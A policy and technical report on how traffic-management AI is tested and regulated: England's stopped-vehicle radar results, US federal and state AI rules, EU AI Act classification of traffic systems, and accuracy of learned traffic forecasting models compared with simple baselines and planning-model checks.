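It also changed the test, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Second annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network*. Staff began leaving out any alert they could not fully verify, usually because the camera had been pointing elsewhere when the vehicle stopped. This removed 3,286 of 3,850 alerts, or 85%.

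The regulator asked for proof that the software itself had improved, not just that the scoring had changed. For the three pilot schemes, the company used both the old and new scoring methods on footage from before and after the update. All three measures improved under both methods, so the update worked. Nobody knows how much of the national improvement came from the update, because the company judged it too laborious to repeat the comparison everywhere.

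Leaving out unverified alerts is reasonable when calculating the detection rate. When no camera was watching, the footage shows a stop only if the radar raised an alert and an operator then turned a camera towards it, so counting those stops would have added successes but no misses. The effect on the false-alert rate is harder to judge. If an operator turns a camera and finds an empty lane, either the radar was wrong or the car had left, and on the M20 more than half of the verified stops lasted less than 135 seconds. The new method drops such cases, so its 6% false-alert rate covers only the 564 alerts that remained. If every unverified alert had been false, the rate would have been 86%. The true rate was probably far lower, since the regulator's staff saw many fewer false alerts in a control room than they had a year before, but no test has measured it.

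The specification also sets 20 seconds as a limit for each alert, whereas National Highways reports the average. At the regulator's request, the company now also publishes the share of detections made in time. The Office of Rail and Road's *Fourth annual assessment of safety performance on the strategic road network* (2026) reports that in 2025 the radar detected 786 of 926 stops and that 88% of those detections came within 20 seconds, so it detected about 75% of all stops in time. The specification counts a stop as detected only if the report falls within the performance limits, so on a strict reading the system missed its main target in both 2024 and 2025. Highways Magazine applied the 20-second limit to the 2023 results for individual schemes and found that fewer than half passed, with the worst reaching 47%.

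National averages also hide weak sites. In 2025, the schemes, which have three targets each, missed 13 of 75. On part of the M1 between junctions 13 and 16, the system detected 22 of 29 stops, and detection fell below 80% for the third year running. One such result is weak evidence of a problem, because a system with a true detection rate of exactly 80% would score that low or lower in more than a third of samples of 29. Three failures in a row are harder to attribute to chance, and the company traced the first two to separate equipment faults. Some schemes may also have passed by chance.

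A 24-hour test also covers only one day's weather. Navtech advertises its radar as working in fog, snow and heavy rain, but the 2023 tests took place between June and October. The Office of Rail and Road had recommended that National Highways consider larger samples and more frequent tests, and the company is investigating video analytics to check footage from outside the 24-hour period. Such software usually relies on machine learning, so National Highways would have to measure the software's errors before relying on it to check the radar.

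The warning also depends on electronic message signs, which were available 89% of the time in December 2025, against a target of 95%. A driver approaching a broken sign gets no warning from it, however quickly the radar reacts. The regulator does not expect firm conclusions before 2028 on whether the wider safety programme, which includes the radar, has reduced the number and length of stops in live lanes. Its 2026 report does not cover a speed-camera fault that became known in 2025 and led to wrongful enforcement against some drivers, because the Department for Transport has started a separate independent investigation.

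### Federal rules for high-impact AI

The main US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, entitled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to adopt AI faster and sets conditions for "high-impact" uses. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum that had similar elements, though the Federation of American Scientists describes the new approach as more flexible and as leaving more to each agency.

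Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects, among other things, people's rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including traffic control systems that perform safety-critical functions, but an agency can still conclude that a particular system doesn't meet the definition. An agency could argue, for example, that software which only advises an operator is not a "principal basis" for a decision, even if the operator accepts nearly every suggestion.

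Before deploying a high-impact system, an agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor performance, train the system's operators, and keep enough human oversight to intervene. It must also give people affected by a decision a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. These seven minimum practices cover most of what an operator, an approving authority or an affected person would ask for. They include no figure comparable to the radar's 80%, so each agency decides what counts as passing a test.

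The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) sets out a procedure for this. The branch that wants to use a system first judges whether it is high-impact. The department's chief data and AI officer reviews that judgement, consults a committee of safety, rights and security experts, and decides. The branch can appeal to a board chaired by the deputy secretary. A high-impact system can go live only after the officer and the committee have approved an impact assessment and a plan for reducing its risks.

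The branch must also keep a way of doing the job without AI. If monitoring shows that the system no longer meets the minimum practices, the chief data and AI officer has it suspended and staff return to the other method. National Highways' machine-learning page has no equivalent requirement. Parts of the procedure were still only planned in 2025. The department expected automated tools to report on model performance and changes in the data "eventually". A branch can obtain a waiver if compliance would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and the officer must recertify each waiver every year.

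The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) followed with a formal policy, Order 1351.41. The published copy has 26 August 2026 in its header but gives the effective date as "JULY XX, 2026", so the start date is unclear. Under the order, the department lists its AI uses in a public inventory, and its branches have six months to report systems that predate the policy. The order also requires human oversight at every stage, from design to retirement.

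The order has two weak points. A branch can request a waiver for "a compelling business reason", which appears to be an easier test than the one in the compliance plan. The department will also delete generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days, although staff must first move any official records into a proper archive. After that, an investigator would have only what staff had saved.

### What the federal policy leaves uncovered

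The order applies to AI that the department's staff use on its own systems, but not to AI that regulated companies or recipients of federal funding use or develop. For roads, this exclusion matters more than any of the order's requirements.

State governments own the interstates and most other major highways, while cities and counties own most local roads. The order therefore does not cover the owners of nearly all the traffic signals, variable speed limits, wrong-way detectors and enforcement cameras that drivers meet, even when federal money paid for the equipment. It also does not cover vehicle makers or driverless-car companies, because they are regulated businesses. The main traffic control that the department runs itself is air traffic control, through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The order applies there, but the chief data and AI officer delegates approval of the FAA's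 uses of AI.

A federal agency that used a learned model to control road traffic would have to presume the model was high-impact, test it, assess it and keep a fallback. No federal AI policy requires this of a state that runs the same model on an interstate with a federal grant. Other federal rules still apply, such as the national standard for road signs, but they govern what a sign may show, not how well a model chooses what to show.

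The order may still let the department attach testing or record-keeping conditions to its grants, because the heads of the department's contracting offices must ensure that the use of AI in contracts and "financial assistance agreements" is appropriate. The order does not define "appropriate", though, so each office decides whether a state has to show anything. If the department's own staff build a model for a state, it also belongs in the public inventory, but being listed does not mean the model has been reviewed for safety.

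The U.S. Department of Transportation also offers states advice. Its safety centre for highly automated systems published a white paper on AI assurance in April 2024. *Get AI-Ready*, a page for state and local agencies from the department's office for transport technology (ITS JPO), describes the paper as a framework for evaluating AI throughout its life, including risk assessment and the assurance of data and design. The centre followed it with *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (2024), which acknowledges that research had not sufficiently explored how to assess and reduce AI risks in transport.

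States are not required to follow either paper. The planned framework for testing and validating AI will probably be more useful to state agencies, as it is meant to give them and their suppliers common definitions and acceptance criteria. ITS JPO still marks its resources on testing and on procurement as "coming soon".

### What the states have adopted

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs*, a study for Louisiana's transportation department, Egge, Tate and colleagues (2026) found more than 60 uses of AI in state transportation agencies and no state that prohibits it. Their survey of statewide policies found that the rules were uneven in November 2025.

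| Statewide policy on agencies' use of AI | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 states | Florida, Michigan, South Carolina |
| Guidance only | 3 states | Illinois, Oregon, South Dakota |
| Binding, without prior approval | 21 states and Washington, D.C. | California, North Carolina, Texas |
| Binding, with approval or review | 9 states | Georgia, Louisiana, Virginia |

States that require approval do so in different ways. Virginia has four levels of approval before deployment. Indiana requires an assessment of the agency's readiness and a new evaluation each year. Louisiana's agencies must send any AI-enabled software to the state's technology office before they buy or install it. These reviews can discourage small experiments, especially where AI is defined broadly. Georgia's definition includes simple machine-learning models, so a basic traffic forecast might need the same clearance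 as a chatbot.

State technology offices wrote most of these policies. The policies mainly address confidential data, bias and inaccurate text, and they don't fit road equipment well. Egge and colleagues found that nearly all of them require a "human in the loop", which the researchers take to mean that a person reviews and approves what the AI does before it acts. A controller that changes traffic signals every few seconds can't meet that rule. An agency would have to treat a person's approval of the whole system as enough, ask for an exception, or conclude that the policy was not written for signals, which would leave them without any AI rule.

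The transportation departments' policies do little to fill the gap. Florida's, from September 2025, requires human involvement, disclosure of AI use and a check of the output for errors and sensitive information. South Carolina's, from October 2024, tells staff to use judgement, keep confidential data out and watch for bias. These instructions are sensible for drafting a report with a chatbot, but they offer little help to an engineer deciding how many missed queues are too many. Tennessee's statewide policy covers only generative AI, so it does not apply to the Interstate 24 speed-limit model. The federal department's policy does not cover the model either, although a federal grant helped to pay for it.

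Most states will buy AI instead of building it, so Egge and colleagues regard procurement as a critical means of control. A contract can require what a policy leaves out, such as notice before the supplier retrains a model. Georgia already tells its agencies to specify in the contract who owns a model's input and output data. The person who drafts the tender may have more influence over a signal controller's safety than the state's AI policy.

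Egge and colleagues warn that the legal frameworks for assigning blame are still developing for crashes where an AI-assisted decision contributes to injuries. They advise agencies to consider carefully where they are comfortable using AI for consequential decisions.

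## The EU AI Act and traffic control

US federal rules do not bind the states and cities that own most traffic signals. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, binds both a city that runs traffic lights controlled by machine learning and the company that sold them. Most of its duties apply to AI that it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed as high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Few duties apply to a traffic system that is not high-risk, so a road authority's obligations depend largely on the meaning of "safety component".

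### What counts as a safety component

Under the 2024 text, a component qualified as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure endangered people or property. The Act did not define "safety function", and lawmakers came to think that it could therefore cover too many systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, defines a component as having a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The provider determines that purpose. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

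The amendment kept the failure test. Under one new clause, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or automation is not a safety component, but under another, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still is. A learned signal controller sold purely to cut delay would therefore be a safety component if a fault could give two crossing streams of traffic a green light.

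The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out seven weeks before the EU adopted the amendment and are narrower. Their test is whether a system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that would lead to physical harm. Six functions qualify: detecting dangerous situations, detecting critical maintenance needs, preventing harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, and supervising another safety system. None of the six covers a component that protects nobody but could injure people if it failed.

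Providers should also consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. Signal cabinets commonly contain a separate circuit that blocks conflicting green signals regardless of the software's output, so a manufacturer could argue that its learned model is not a safety component. That argument would be weaker for the Interstate 24 speed limits, because the fixed rules there don't catch a missed queue warning.

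The Commission adds the condition that the user must be a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has identified under a 2022 EU directive on the resilience of essential services. Two cities could therefore run the same controller, with the high-risk rules applying in only one of them. The relevant category also leaves out public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their activity, which probably excludes many small towns. A critical entity need not tell its suppliers its status and can instead ask for compliance in its tender documents, so a supplier may not know whether its product is high-risk in a given city. Drivers are even less likely to know.

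The basis for this condition is debatable. In point 2, the word "critical" comes before "digital infrastructure", not before "road traffic". The Commission derives the condition from the Act's general definition of critical infrastructure, but a court could read the Act differently. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

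The guidelines also seem to be unfinished. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for them, but the European Commission published the draft on 19 May, and the consultation ran until 23 June. In September the *Critical Infrastructure* page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site still referred to "draft Guidelines", and no final version appears to have followed. A road authority buying a system now has only the draft to go by.

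### Sorting real systems

The draft's clearest example of a high-risk system is AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights. A system that detects overweight loads on weak bridges is also high-risk, as is one that uses live water levels to manage road traffic at locks when there is a risk of flooding. An analytics platform that suggests how to improve traffic flow is not high-risk, because it does not trigger changes itself. Predictive maintenance is not high-risk if it is only one safeguard among several.

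The systems described earlier in this report all run outside the EU. The table classifies them as if a European critical entity used them.

| System | Probable class under the draft | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto's learned signal controller | High-risk | It sets the lights itself |
| Interstate 24 speed limits | High-risk | It posts the limits that warn drivers of queues |
| Wrong-way detection that switches on signs | High-risk | It detects a danger and acts on it |
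| Washington State's truck-parking forecast | Not high-risk | It only supplies information |
| Texas tool for timing lane closures | Probably not high-risk | It helps staff to plan roadworks |
| England's stopped-vehicle radar | Probably outside the Act | Engineers wrote its rules, so it is probably not AI |

Because the Act regulates systems by technique, a learned detector doing the same job as the rule-based radar on the same motorway would have to meet the full set of duties, while the radar is subject to none of them. This is odd, because a stranded driver would depend on either in the same way.

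Some of the Commission's reasons are hard to reconcile. It excludes the analytics platform partly because "traffic systems can function without it". Yet it includes the bridge detector, which it compares to an emergency button, while noting that staff do not need it to manage the bridge. Under the Act's preamble, a safety component of critical infrastructure is one that the infrastructure can run without, so being dispensable in this way ought to count towards inclusion. The Commission's treatment of maintenance is also confusing, since software that finds worn parts is among the six qualifying functions and predictive maintenance is among the exclusions. The difference seems to be whether other safeguards would catch the same fault.

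The strangest inclusion is a tool that translates conversations between a control centre and drivers in real time. It only passes on information, so it looks like the "merely supportive" software that the Commission excludes.

### An adviser that staff almost always follow

Software might monitor motorway cameras and recommend closing a lane when a car has stopped in it. If the operator who must confirm each recommendation does so 99 times out of 100, the software is in practice closing the lane, even though the operator formally does so.

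The Commission's general rules suggest that such a tool is high-risk, because classification depends on a system's purpose and adding a human does not change that. The Act exempts Annex III systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but software that makes a specific recommendation on a case is too influential to count as preparatory. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), expects the exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than a supporting task.

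The tool must still be a safety component, and the Service Desk's examples conflict on what counts as one. Two of its electricity examples are close to the lane tool. Software that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk. Software that warns the grid control centre of a coming outage is not, because it "only enriches the decision-making options" of the staff. A further example, in which an operator checks the anomalies that the software finds, is also not high-risk, though it is difficult to see a real difference between it and the first example.

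The Service Desk defends excluding the outage warning because a false warning causes no outage, which is true but ignores missed warnings. A false alarm from the lane tool delays some drivers by a few minutes, but if the tool misses a stopped car and the operators no longer watch the cameras because they rely on it, nobody closes the lane.

What staff would do without the tool is a better guide to its classification than the acceptance rate, because the provider has to classify the system before anyone has used it. If staff would still watch the cameras, the tool only supplements their monitoring and the exclusion is reasonable. If the authority has planned its staffing around the tool, a failure would endanger people and the tool meets the failure test in the amended Act. The draft guidelines don't include staffing as a criterion. Under them, a provider can probably keep its product out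 of the high-risk class by describing it as decision support and designing it not to close the lane itself.

### What a high-risk system owes

Providers of road-traffic AI assess their own compliance, without an outside certifier. National market surveillance authorities then enforce the rules, and under the amendment they keep this role even when one company supplies both the system and the general-purpose model inside it.

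Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life and to test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Interstate 24 acceptance checklist had no published limit on missed warnings, and a European equivalent would need one. But the Act sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider could choose a lenient one and still formally comply. The Act also requires training data to suit the place where the system will run, a protection that the imaginary bridge manager with the warm-weather model lacked.

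The system must record events automatically, and both the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must keep any logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough for an inquiry that opens promptly, but an injured driver may sue years later, so a careful authority would keep the logs longer.

The instructions to the deployer must state how accurate the system is, which conditions are likely to degrade it and how to interpret its output. For the queue sign, those conditions would include fog. The provider must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it, and must account for people's tendency to over-trust machines. The Act requires oversight that fits the system's autonomy and risk, but does not require a person to approve each output, so unlike many US state policies it leaves room for a learned signal controller.

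The deployer must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation, and suspend it if it seems dangerous. A road authority that commissions its own model and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer. An authority that substantially modifies a system it has bought also becomes the provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the original supplier must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, so authorities should check for such a clause before they sign.

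Under the Act, a model that continues to learn after release also needs no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one, though other substantial changes do require one. This partly solves the problem that an approval covers only one version of a model, provided that the first assessment tested the range of planned changes.

Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The article also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident.

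| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious injury or serious damage to property | 15 days |

The two-day reporting limit probably rarely applies to roads, because the disruption must be "irreversible". If a signal controller fails and gridlocks a city until midnight, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible because the traffic cleared. Near misses do not count. Providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, possibly including some road operators, report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

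Under Article 73, the provider must investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A provider that retrained its model after a fatal crash before telling the authorities, and kept no copy of the old one, would probably break this rule.

### Why road users get no explanation

These duties serve the operator, the regulator and the investigator. Article 86 gives the fourth audience, the affected person, a right to an explanation, but the text reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* excludes systems "listed under point 2" of Annex III, which covers road traffic. For other high-risk Annex III systems, the deployer must, on request, explain the AI's role in a decision based on the system's output and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly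 significant effects on the person and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 27 also exempts point 2 systems. It requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use any other high-risk Annex III system. The 2026 amendment changed other paragraphs of Article 27 but kept the exemption. Providers enter most Annex III systems in an EU database, much of it public, but enter point 2 systems in national registers.

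Article 86 gives no reason for the exception, but there are reasonable ones. A traffic light makes decisions about streams of vehicles rather than named people, and waiting forty seconds at a red light is much less serious than losing a benefit or a job, so most road users would have no claim under Article 86 even without the exception. Explanations could also create a security risk. The European Commission notes that critical infrastructure operators often limit what they disclose to suppliers, and a detailed account of how a controller responds to its sensors could help someone disrupt it. Finally, people hurt in a crash can still go to court.

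Protecting security does not really require a blanket exception. Article 86 requires an explanation only of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, which is far less detail than a design document contains. Its second paragraph also allows EU or national law to restrict the right to an explanation, and lawmakers could have used that provision to protect sensitive details.

Some traffic decisions concern individual drivers rather than streams of vehicles. Suppose a learned model set the speed limits on a European motorway and cameras fined drivers for exceeding them. Each fine would have legal effects on one person and depend on the limit the model chose. A driver would want the right to an explanation in Article 86, but the exception probably removes it. The driver could still contest the fine under national law, though without a right under the Act to learn how the authority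 arrived at the limit. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its overview of the law, says AI needs regulating partly because people often can't find out why a system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to assess.

The exemption from impact assessments is harder to defend. An assessment covers effects on groups, so it is relevant even though a signal never makes decisions about named individuals. One of the Commission's own high-risk examples is a traffic control system that can give certain road users priority over others. If such a system learns to favour cars on main roads, people who cross slowly, including some old or disabled people, will wait longer or have less time to cross. An assessment beforehand could identify this problem at low cost, without publishing anything an attacker could use.

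Road users have some indirect ways to get a traffic control system examined. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, and the amended Article 77 lets bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through that authority. An equality body could use this power to examine a signal controller, but it would first have to suspect a problem.

### Sixteen months' delay

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one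 in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

The delay covers the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. Incident reporting and Article 86 are in another chapter, which has applied since August 2026. The earlier date makes little practical difference, because no traffic system counts as high-risk until the classification rules start.

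The Act applies to systems already in use on 2 December 2027 only once their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that installs a learned signal controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without meeting the Act's requirements. A private motorway company could do so indefinitely if the design did not change significantly. The grace period also covers identical units sold later, provided the supplier sold at least one before 2 December 2027.

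The rule on significant changes gives suppliers a reason to leave a system's design alone. The amendment does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant change, so a cautious supplier might stop retraining and let its model go out of date.

### Why vehicles follow a separate route

Annex III does not cover cars. AI that serves as a safety component of a regulated product falls under Article 6(1), and Annex I lists the relevant product laws. Section B of Annex I includes the EU's type-approval laws for motor vehicles, and almost none of the Act's own requirements apply to products under those laws. Future rules under the vehicle laws are supposed to introduce equivalents of Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data, logs, oversight and accuracy, but the amendment gives no date beyond "in due course".

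Under this arrangement, manufacturers do not face a second approval system in addition to type approval and the safety case that the UN's rules on automated driving require. Civil aviation law is also in Section B, and under an amendment to that law, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for safety-related AI.

When a learned model sends a speed limit to an automated car by radio, the AI Act may govern the model, while vehicle law governs how the car responds. If the car then crashes, Article 73 of the Act covers the road authority's part in the crash, and the vehicle rules cover the car's part. In the meantime, the amendment lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in vehicles, under a plan that the company must agree with the national authority.

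## Traffic forecasts from learned models

Control rooms need traffic forecasts for the next few minutes or the next hour, so that staff can change signs and signals before a queue forms. Planners need forecasts for twenty years ahead to help decide whether to build a road and how wide to make it. Staff can check a short-term forecast against actual traffic within the hour, but planners have to wait until the forecast year to check theirs. A short-term forecast that only informs operators would probably also fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk class, so the evidence for it depends largely on what the authority demands.

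### Predicting speeds from neighbouring sensors

Most of the recent models for short-term forecasting are graph neural networks. They treat each roadside sensor as a point on a graph and link sensors that are a short distance apart by road, with stronger links for closer pairs. The model takes each sensor's readings for the past hour, usually in twelve five-minute steps, and predicts the next twelve.

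The network turns each sensor's readings into a list of numbers that summarises its recent traffic. It then updates each summary by mixing in those of the linked sensors. A simple version of the update is

*h*ᵢ′ = σ(*W*₀*h*ᵢ + *W*₁ Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ)

where *h*ᵢ is the summary for sensor *i*, *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to sensor *j*, *W*₀ and *W*₁ are weights that the model learns in training, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. After one update, a summary reflects the sensor's immediate neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. If traffic a mile ahead has slowed, the predicted speed here can fall before the local reading does.

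The most effective models learn the links between locations instead of taking them from the road map, according to the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026). This makes their forecasts harder to explain, because a learned link need not correspond to any road.

Researchers mostly compare models on METR-LA, which holds speeds from 207 sensors on Los Angeles highways, and PEMS-BAY, which covers 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Graph WaveNet, a 2019 model that many papers use as a baseline, has an average error of 3.53 mph when forecasting Los Angeles speeds an hour ahead. *ST-GFM* (2026) reports an error 12.2% lower, at about 3.1 mph.

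Differences between the newest models are often tiny. On the Los Angeles data, the gap between ST-GFM and TITAN is about as large as the random variation between training runs. T-Graphormer does better than ST-GFM on forecasts an hour ahead when the measure gives extra weight to large errors. Large errors matter most in a control room, so the model with the lowest average error may not be the right one to buy.

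Simple formulas also do better than older comparisons suggested. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (Martin, Heilig and colleagues, 2026) tuned a linear formula that uses only a sensor's own readings from the past hour and the time of day.

| Average error over the next hour | Los Angeles | Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula, own past hour only | 4.10 mph | 2.25 mph |
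| Linear formula, own past hour and time of day | 3.75 mph | 2.07 mph |
| Graph WaveNet | 3.03 mph | 1.59 mph |
| D²STGNN, the best graph network in the comparison | 2.88 mph | 1.52 mph |

An engineer can read every weight in the linear formula, and using it raises the average error by less than 1 mph. That might be a good trade-off for a travel-time sign. But the averages include long periods of free-flowing traffic, as the Tennessee controller's 98% included quiet nights, and neighbouring sensors probably help most when a queue is starting.

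### Crashes and changed habits

Historical traffic data mix ordinary days with days disrupted by crashes, usually without labels. In *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that a model trained on this mixture learns a compromise between the two. When a crash blocks the road, the model's forecast follows the usual daily pattern while the real flow collapses.

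Supplying a forecasting model with crash records helps, but it does not close the gap between the model's errors in normal conditions and after accidents. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Towards Resilient Transportation*, using a model that was given accident data.

| Data | Normal error | Error after accidents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo expressways (speed) | 6.37 | 8.98 | 41% |
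| San Diego (vehicle counts) | 16.75 | 22.36 | 33% |
| Bay Area (vehicle counts) | 19.82 | 26.95 | 36% |

The Tokyo error after accidents was 10.97 without the accident data. Fan and colleagues also added incident records, and on data from Alameda County, California, their model's average error was 5.65% lower than the next best model's. Their formula for how a crash's effect fades is odd. At the published setting, the effect falls to about 1% of full strength after fifteen minutes, but the paper's own illustration shows a two-hour disruption. Other parts of the model presumably account for the longer effects.

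Their test also assumes that the model receives each incident record in the same five-minute interval as the incident. The incident records on Interstate 24 lagged by more than nine minutes, so an authority should test such a model with records delayed as much as its own.

After an incident, a model's forecast error can rise by one measure and fall by another, so a supplier could truthfully quote either. *TraffiDent* (2024) tested eight models on California traffic counts. For DCRNN, a well-known graph network, the average error in forecasts half an hour ahead rose from 14.84 vehicles to 16.92 after incidents, but the percentage error fell from 14.3% to 11.7%. The percentage error also fell for the other seven models. Incidents probably cluster on busy roads at busy times, where the same percentage error represents more vehicles.

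A learned model can forecast traffic less accurately than "persistence", the assumption that nothing will change. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) found that a learned model predicted queues better than persistence in normal traffic. In simulated incidents, however, the model's queue error was 8.9 times that of persistence one step ahead and 5.9 times six steps ahead. Any authority can run this comparison with little effort, and persistence should replace the learned model during incidents if it is more accurate then.

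Crashes also happen at locations where the training data contain none. Saroj and Myers (2026), in *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction*, trained a model on simulated traffic around Nashville. Its travel-time error was 9.67% overall, but 13.62% for incidents at thirty locations excluded from training.

Travel habits change more slowly. The usual benchmarks barely test for this because they typically test a model only a few weeks after its training period, as *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* (2024) points out. *SeoulMMOD* (2026) trained five models on trips between Seoul's districts in 2024 and tested them on 2025 trips, and all five had larger errors than on 2024 data. *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years* (2024) tested models on the same California sensors in different years,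 and even methods designed for such changes lost accuracy. An acceptance test is therefore weak evidence of a model's accuracy the following year, which the authority can check only by continuing to compare forecasts with readings.

### How planners test a model

Planning models usually represent travel explicitly. Modellers divide an area into zones, estimate how many trips people make between each pair, and have software assign the trips to routes until no driver could save time or money by switching. They then calibrate the model by adjusting it to fit observed traffic, and validate it by comparing it with data they did not use for calibration.

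For England, the Department for Transport (DfT) sets out the checks in DfT's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling*. One is the GEH statistic, which compares a modelled hourly flow *M* with a counted flow *C*:

GEH = √(2(*M* − *C*)² / (*M* + *C*))

A flow passes if the result is below 5, and the guideline is that more than 85% of flows should pass.

| Modelled flow | Counted flow | Difference | GEH | Below 5? |
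|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 1,000 | 10% | 3.1 | Yes |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 20% | 6.0 | No |
| 150 | 100 | 50% | 4.5 | Yes |
| 5,400 | 5,000 | 8% | 5.5 | No |

The formula allows larger percentage errors on quiet roads than on busy ones, which is sensible because fifty extra cars an hour rarely matter but several hundred might. DfT also accepts a flow that meets a simpler rule, such as being within 15% of the count for flows between 700 and 2,700 vehicles an hour. Modelled journey times should be within 15% of surveyed times, or within a minute if that is more, on more than 85% of routes.

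DfT warns that meeting these standards does not make a model fit for purpose, and that missing them does not make it unfit. It also tells modellers not to distort their estimates of trips just to match the counts. This warning matters even more for machine learning, because training a model means adjusting it to match the data. A flexible enough model will pass the GEH test on any counts it trained on, whether or not it has learned anything about why people travel. Evidence that it can forecast traffic has to come from counts kept out of training, preferably on roads that were not in the training data at all.

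### Why a match today says little about 2045

Suppose two models both predict 1,000 vehicles an hour on a road that carries 1,000. The first scales its prediction with the number of nearby residents and the second with the number of nearby jobs. If the number of residents grows by 20% and the number of jobs falls by 5% by 2045, the first model will predict 1,200 vehicles an hour and the second 950. Both match today's traffic exactly, with a GEH of zero, so today's counts can't show which is right, and a road that hasn't been built has no counts to check against.

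Learned models have a further problem, because a forecast for 2045 may involve conditions outside their training data. *Learning traffic flows* (2025) trained several neural networks to imitate the route-assignment stage of a planning model. The best of them performed fairly well when 90% of the roads had capacities outside the training range, but all of them failed when total demand exceeded its training range by up to 25%. The paper attributes this failure to the narrow range of demand in training. Traffic that grows by about 1.1% a year grows by 25% in twenty years, so an increase of that size is an ordinary planning question.

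Here the researchers could have used the planning model to generate training examples with higher demand. This is not possible for a model trained on real traffic, because there are no observations from 2045 yet.

### How past forecasts turned out

A review for the National Academies compared forecasts with later traffic on about 1,300 completed road projects. Actual traffic was about 6% below forecast on average, but individual forecasts missed by an average of 17% in either direction, and 90% of projects had traffic between 38% below forecast and 37% above it. For a road with a forecast of 20,000 vehicles a day, that is a range of 12,400 to 27,400.

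Most of these errors would not have changed the number of lanes needed. Traffic was high enough to need an extra lane in 1% of cases and low enough to need fewer in 4%. But the sample was not random, and it included routine jobs such as repaving, which are probably easier to forecast than new roads. Most earlier studies of toll-free roads had found traffic 3% to 11% above forecast, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the projects and years a study covers.

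Much of the error came from the economy. Each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year was associated with about 3% less traffic, and forecasters tended to assume that current conditions would last. No traffic model, learned or otherwise, would have corrected this. Regional travel models were off by 17% on average, compared with 22% for forecasts extrapolated from past traffic counts. A learned model that extrapolates from counts has more in common with the second group, which is a reason for caution about using such a model alone.

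The Indian Street Bridge in Palm City, Florida, illustrates DfT's warning about validation. Its model matched existing traffic reasonably well, but the bridge carried 60% less traffic than forecast. When researchers put in the correct figures for jobs, population and fuel prices, the gap only narrowed to 56%, and they could not explain the rest. On the South Bay Expressway in San Diego, a private toll road that opened just before the 2008 recession, the operator responded to low traffic by raising tolls, which reduced traffic further. The company went bankrupt in 2010, and the regional planning agency bought the road and cut the tolls.

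The researchers struggled most to obtain the forecasts, since few agencies archive them. An agency can't learn why a forecast was wrong unless it keeps the forecast, its inputs and the model version.

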